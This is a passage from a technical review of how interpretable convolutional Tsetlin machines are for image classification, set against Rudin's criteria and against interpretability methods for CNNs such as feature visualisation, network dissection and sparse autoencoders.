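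The chip's accuracy was 97.42% on MNIST, 84.54% on Fashion-MNIST and 82.55% on Kuzushiji-MNIST, the same as in software. Compared with the 2019 machine, which had 80,000 clauses, the chip scores about two points lower on MNIST, nearly seven lower on Fashion-MNIST and more than thirteen lower on Kuzushiji-MNIST, where 128 clauses are probably too few for all the ways of writing each character. For the photographs in CIFAR-10, Tunheim and colleagues give only estimates for a larger chip that they haven't built. They cite an existing digital chip that reaches 86% on CIFAR-10 with a binary neural network, whose weights are restricted to two values.

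## Can people read what it has learned, and is that more than a CNN offers?

Granmo and colleagues write that interpretable rules are crucial for high-stakes decisions, citing *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* by Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin criticised the habit of using a model that nobody can follow and then building a second model to explain it. The second model can't be entirely faithful, because if it matched the first exactly, nobody would need the first. She prefers models that people can follow directly. One example is a list of three if-then rules that predicts from age, sex and earlier offences whether the police will arrest someone within two years. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 inputs that US courts use.

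The claim has lasted. Years later, Thambawita and colleagues still called a trained Tsetlin machine "a readable rule set", again citing Rudin. Sharma and colleagues go further and claim that it natively meets three challenges that Rudin set for the field: logical models, sparse scoring systems, and interpretability for particular domains such as vision. For logical models, at least, this is too generous. Rudin asks for a model that minimises

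share of training examples misclassified + λ × size of the model,

where λ is the price of one more condition. At λ = 0.01, a condition has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. Rudin objects to methods that use 200 conditions where 5 would do. CTM training doesn't search for the smallest set of rules, and the 2019 machine for MNIST had 80,000 of them.

Images are a special case for interpretability. Rudin thinks that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense" and offers no general definition of an interpretable image classifier. How interpretable the CTM is depends largely on whether a reader wants to understand a single clause, follow one decision or understand the whole model. It is strongest on single clauses.

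### Reading one clause

Granmo and colleagues print ten clauses from their MNIST machine. They label one of them the upper left of a 0. These are the lower five rows of its 10 × 10 window, where 1 marks a pixel that must be on, 0 a pixel that must be off, and a star a pixel that may be either:

```
0 0 0 0 0 0 * * * 1
0 0 0 * * 0 * 1 1 1
0 * 0 0 * * 1 1 1 *
* * * * * 1 1 1 * 0
0 0 * * 1 1 * * 0 0
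```

The upper five rows contain only 0s and stars. The clause therefore requires a stroke, two or three pixels wide, that rises from the bottom of the window to its right edge, with empty space above it and to its left. Its position literals allow six columns and three rows, or 18 of the 361 window positions, all on the left side of the image, where the outer curve of the digit 0 would be.

Anyone can check by hand whether this clause matches a new image. The clause has more than sixty pixel literals, but a reader sees them as a single stroke rather than a list of conditions. This tends to support Rudin's remark about pixels.

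The ten clauses are weak evidence about readability in general. Granmo and colleagues selected them to show how several patterns form a digit, and didn't ask any readers to interpret them. They call the patterns relatively easy to interpret compared with a neural network, but they show no patterns from a network. They also chose the label themselves, and some 6s and 8s probably have the curve that the clause describes in the same place.

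### Reading all of them

Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues, including Granmo, concede in *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size* (2023) that "large clause pools tend to produce clauses with many literals" and that this makes the clauses less interpretable. They therefore limit clause length. While a clause exceeds the limit, Type Ib feedback replaces Type Ia, so the clause loses literals even when it matches an image of its class. Type II feedback is unchanged and can still push a clause over the limit temporarily.

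They tested this on MNIST with a convolutional machine of 8,000 clauses per digit. The table gives the peak accuracy of the worst of five runs. The last column is the average clause length multiplied by 8,000.

| Limit | Accuracy (%) | Literals per clause | Literals per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.94 | 18.6 | 149,000 |
| 2 | 60.55 | 15.3 | 122,000 |
| 4 | 95.93 | 5.8 | 46,000 |
| 8 | 99.22 | 7.1 | 57,000 |
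| 16 | 99.33 | 13.4 | 107,000 |
| 32 | 99.29 | 23.5 | 188,000 |
| 64 | 99.30 | 34.2 | 274,000 |
| None | 99.28 | 40.3 | 322,000 |

Limiting each clause to 16 literals removes two thirds of the literals without reducing accuracy. With a limit of 1 or 2, the machine performs very badly, because a convolutional clause usually needs literals for both a shape and its position. These clauses also don't stay short, because they match so many wrong images that Type II feedback keeps adding new literals, and training never settles.

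This is a real improvement, but 107,000 literals per digit is still far too many to read. At one literal per second, reading the rules for a single digit would take about 30 hours.

Using fewer clauses helps much more. In the plain Tsetlin machine, cutting the number of clauses from 8,000 to 250 shortened the average clause from 47.7 literals to 4.0, without any limit on clause length. The total fell from about 382,000 literals per digit to 1,000, which a patient person could read. But accuracy also fell, from 98.32% to 97.04%. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy, but that claim is mainly about data whose features mean something on their own, which single pixels don't.

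The same paper includes a small human check of a related, non-convolutional machine. This machine sorts unlabelled images of zeros and ones into about 35 clusters, each with one supporting and one opposing clause. The human judge recognised 85% to 89% of the supporting clauses, but only 32% to 39% of the opposing ones.

Abeyrathna and colleagues conclude that shorter clauses are easier to interpret, but these figures hardly show that. The best result for supporting clauses, 88.8%, came with a limit of 1,200 literals out of a possible 1,568. Tighter limits of 400 and 800 gave 84.9% and 85.5%, slightly below the 86.5% with no limit, and results varied by several points between runs. If people recognise a clause as a picture, removing pixels may well make it harder to recognise. The low figure for opposing clauses matters more, because by default half of a Tsetlin machine's clauses vote against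 the class.

Granmo's group had noticed the problem earlier. Abeyrathna, Granmo and Goodwin (2020) proposed clause weights as a remedy in *Extending the Tsetlin Machine with Integer-Weighted Clauses for Increased Interpretability*, and reported that weighted machines used 6.5 times fewer literals on average across five datasets. However, the 2019 CTM already had such weights and still used 8,000 clauses per class.

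Instead of reading thousands of clauses one by one, Blakely and Granmo (2020), in *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines*, score each literal by how many of the clauses voting for a class include it. The scores for an image classifier fit into one picture, but they don't show which literals appear together in a clause. Suppose one machine has the clauses "x1 and x2" and "not x1 and not x2", and another has "x1 and not x2" and "not x1 and x2". All four literals occur once in each machine, so the scores are identical, but the two machines match exactly opposite inputs.

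### Following one decision

Some logical models make single decisions easy to justify. Rudin describes a bank that refuses a loan if any rule on a list is true, such as a rule about four bad trades in the past. The list may contain hundreds of rules, but the bank only has to show the applicant one true rule to fully justify the refusal. Granmo's first formulation of the Tsetlin machine, with OR between the clauses, would have had this property, but the vote removed it. A matching clause is now one contribution among possibly thousands, and the outcome also depends on the vote sums of the other classes.

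Shende and colleagues therefore summarise a decision as a picture. For a given image and class, their method takes every clause that votes for the class and finds the patches it matches. It copies the clause's pixel literals onto a blank canvas at those positions, multiplies them by the clause's weight and adds up the results across clauses. For a digit, red marks pixels that the matching clauses require to be on, blue marks pixels they require to be off, and black marks pixels they ignore.

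The picture is built directly from the clauses, without a second model, but it doesn't fully account for the vote. It leaves out the clauses that vote against the class, and a clause that matches in three places is added three times, although it votes only once. Summing the clauses also hides which pixels had to occur together, as it does in Blakely and Granmo's scores.

Pictures of a whole class are even rougher, because without a particular image there is no matched patch, and a clause's position literals may allow many places. Shende and colleagues draw each clause's pattern at all the permitted places, weighted by how often it matched there during training. They state that an exact representation is impossible for a convolutional machine. The pictures can still be informative. On photographs of faces, those for "smiling" and "high cheekbones" share most of their patterns, which suggests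 that the machine hardly separates the two.

The faces come from CelebA, which has more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. Shende and colleagues found the machine very sensitive to class imbalance, so they used a balanced subset with seven attributes, with the images scaled down to 64 × 64 pixels. On this subset, a coalesced machine with 25,000 clauses reached an F1 score of 86.56%, compared with 88.07% for ResNet50, a 50-layer CNN. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found.

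That is close, but the clauses are less informative than those for digits. The window was only 3 × 3 pixels, so a clause can describe only the colours and position of nine neighbouring pixels. A reader probably couldn't tell how such a clause relates to smiling.

Shende and colleagues also compared their pictures with heatmaps from FullGrad, which uses a network's gradients to mark the regions that matter to its answer. They called their own method superior in traceability, but the comparison was purely visual. They didn't ask readers to work with either kind of picture, and they didn't test faithfulness, for instance by blanking out the marked pixels and checking whether the answer changed. Their pictures do have one clear advantage over heatmaps, since they show what the rules require at each place and not only which places matter.

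### What people can read in a neural network

A heatmap may explain little. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog had essentially the same heatmap for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The case for the CTM would be fairly strong if heatmaps were the only way to examine image networks, but researchers have others.

One is feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step until a chosen unit of the network (a filter or a neuron) responds as strongly as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether the resulting images show how a network processes photographs. They used Inception-V1, a standard CNN in which each unit of the last layer stands for one class. They generated an image for each class and fed it back through the network. If the image for "cat" is a good explanation, it should activate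 much the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from a generated image resembled those from photographs of its class about as little as the activations from photographs of other classes did, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no such image can be a reliable guide to an unknown function. A user can learn almost nothing from the inputs that give the highest and lowest values about the values in between, unless the user already knows that the function is very simple. For Geirhos and colleagues, understanding a unit means being able to predict its response to a new image. A single CTM clause meets this criterion perfectly. They also suggest building networks with more structure to make explanations reliable.

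*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) tested how well people could predict the activations of a CNN's units, and found that photographs helped them more than synthetic images did. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) also tested people, and found that larger models, more data and different designs didn't make single units any easier to understand. These results don't reflect well on neural networks, but both studies measured what people understood. Neither Granmo and colleagues nor Shende and colleagues ran such an experiment on convolutional clauses.

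Another approach attaches words to units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used images with labelled objects, parts, textures and colours, and named a unit after a concept when the regions where the unit was active matched the regions labelled with that concept. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) found that the units of a trained network match human concepts better than random mixtures of the same units would. So CNNs develop some readable parts even when nothing forces them to. But *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, and that a match doesn't prove that the network uses the unit for that concept. To test that, researchers would have to remove the unit and see what changes.

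Circuit analysis looks for groups of connected units that carry out a function together. This is difficult when units respond to several unrelated things, as many do. The reason may be that networks represent more features than they have units.

Sparse autoencoders try to separate these features. An autoencoder of this kind is a second network. It turns the activations h of one layer into a longer list z, in which only a few entries are active, and then reconstructs h from z. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), training minimises

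‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. Ideally, each entry then stands for one concept. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable features in image encoders, image generators and models that combine images with text. This is only indirect evidence about CNNs, since the image encoders were transformers, a different type of network.

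Researchers usually interpret an entry by looking at the images that activate it most. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that this can fail when a feature isn't tied to one part of the image. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise stresses that example images need to be backed by controlled interventions. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) intervenes by giving the image model a blank white picture, switching on one feature and having a language model describe the result. It is still awkward to measure how well an entry can be interpreted. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) scores an entry by how similar its most activating images are to one another, which is convenient but doesn't involve a reader either.

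### Exact rules, approximate explanations

By Rudin's definition, a sparse autoencoder is an explanation because it is a second model that only approximates the first, whereas a clause is part of the classifier itself. A clause therefore describes exactly what its part of the classifier computes, but so do the weights of a CNN. The clause is easier to interpret because it refers directly to pixels and positions, while a filter deep in a CNN takes its inputs from earlier filters, which may themselves depend on other filters.

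Exact rules should be most useful to someone who suspects a specific flaw. Rudin mentions a neural network for x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment, not the patient's illness. With a CTM, an auditor could list every clause that matched the patches containing the word and add up their votes, without reading the other clauses. But Rudin grants that an after-the-fact explanation of the network would also have exposed this error, so the CTM's advantage would be the exact vote count.

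Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can handle about seven things at once, so a decision that rests on hundreds of matching clauses is far too much to follow, even if each clause is clear. The CTM seems to offer more than a CNN to a reader who wants to know precisely what one rule does, but it hasn't been shown to better explain why the whole machine outputs one class rather than another.

Neural networks can also be designed to be interpretable. Rudin's example for images is a network with an added layer of prototypes, which are parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, it compares parts of the photograph with a typical head, throat and wing, and adds up the weighted similarities. These similarities are the actual basis of the decision, and Rudin reports about the same accuracy as for the original network. The network learns its measure of similarity, so a reader can't fully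 check why two heads count as alike. Still, heads and feathers are closer than pixel literals to how people explain which bird they see.

The changes that made Tsetlin machines more accurate have mostly made them harder to read. With adaptive thresholding, a pixel that is "on" is only brighter than its surroundings. With a histogram of gradients, a literal refers to edge directions instead of a pixel. A composite adds up the scaled votes of as many as 22 machines, so a reader has to keep several such encodings in mind. Hnilov's fuzzy clauses can still vote when dozens of their literals are false, so no single literal is required. In the graph-based machine, a literal can stand for a message from another clause, which the reader has to look up first, much as with the filters of a deep CNN. Even for an ordinary CTM with 60,000 clauses, Sharma and colleagues use heatmaps to show what it learned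 from the CIFAR photographs.

The small model on the chip is the exception because its 128 clauses, each with ten weights, would fit on a few pages. However, it is less accurate than the large machines.
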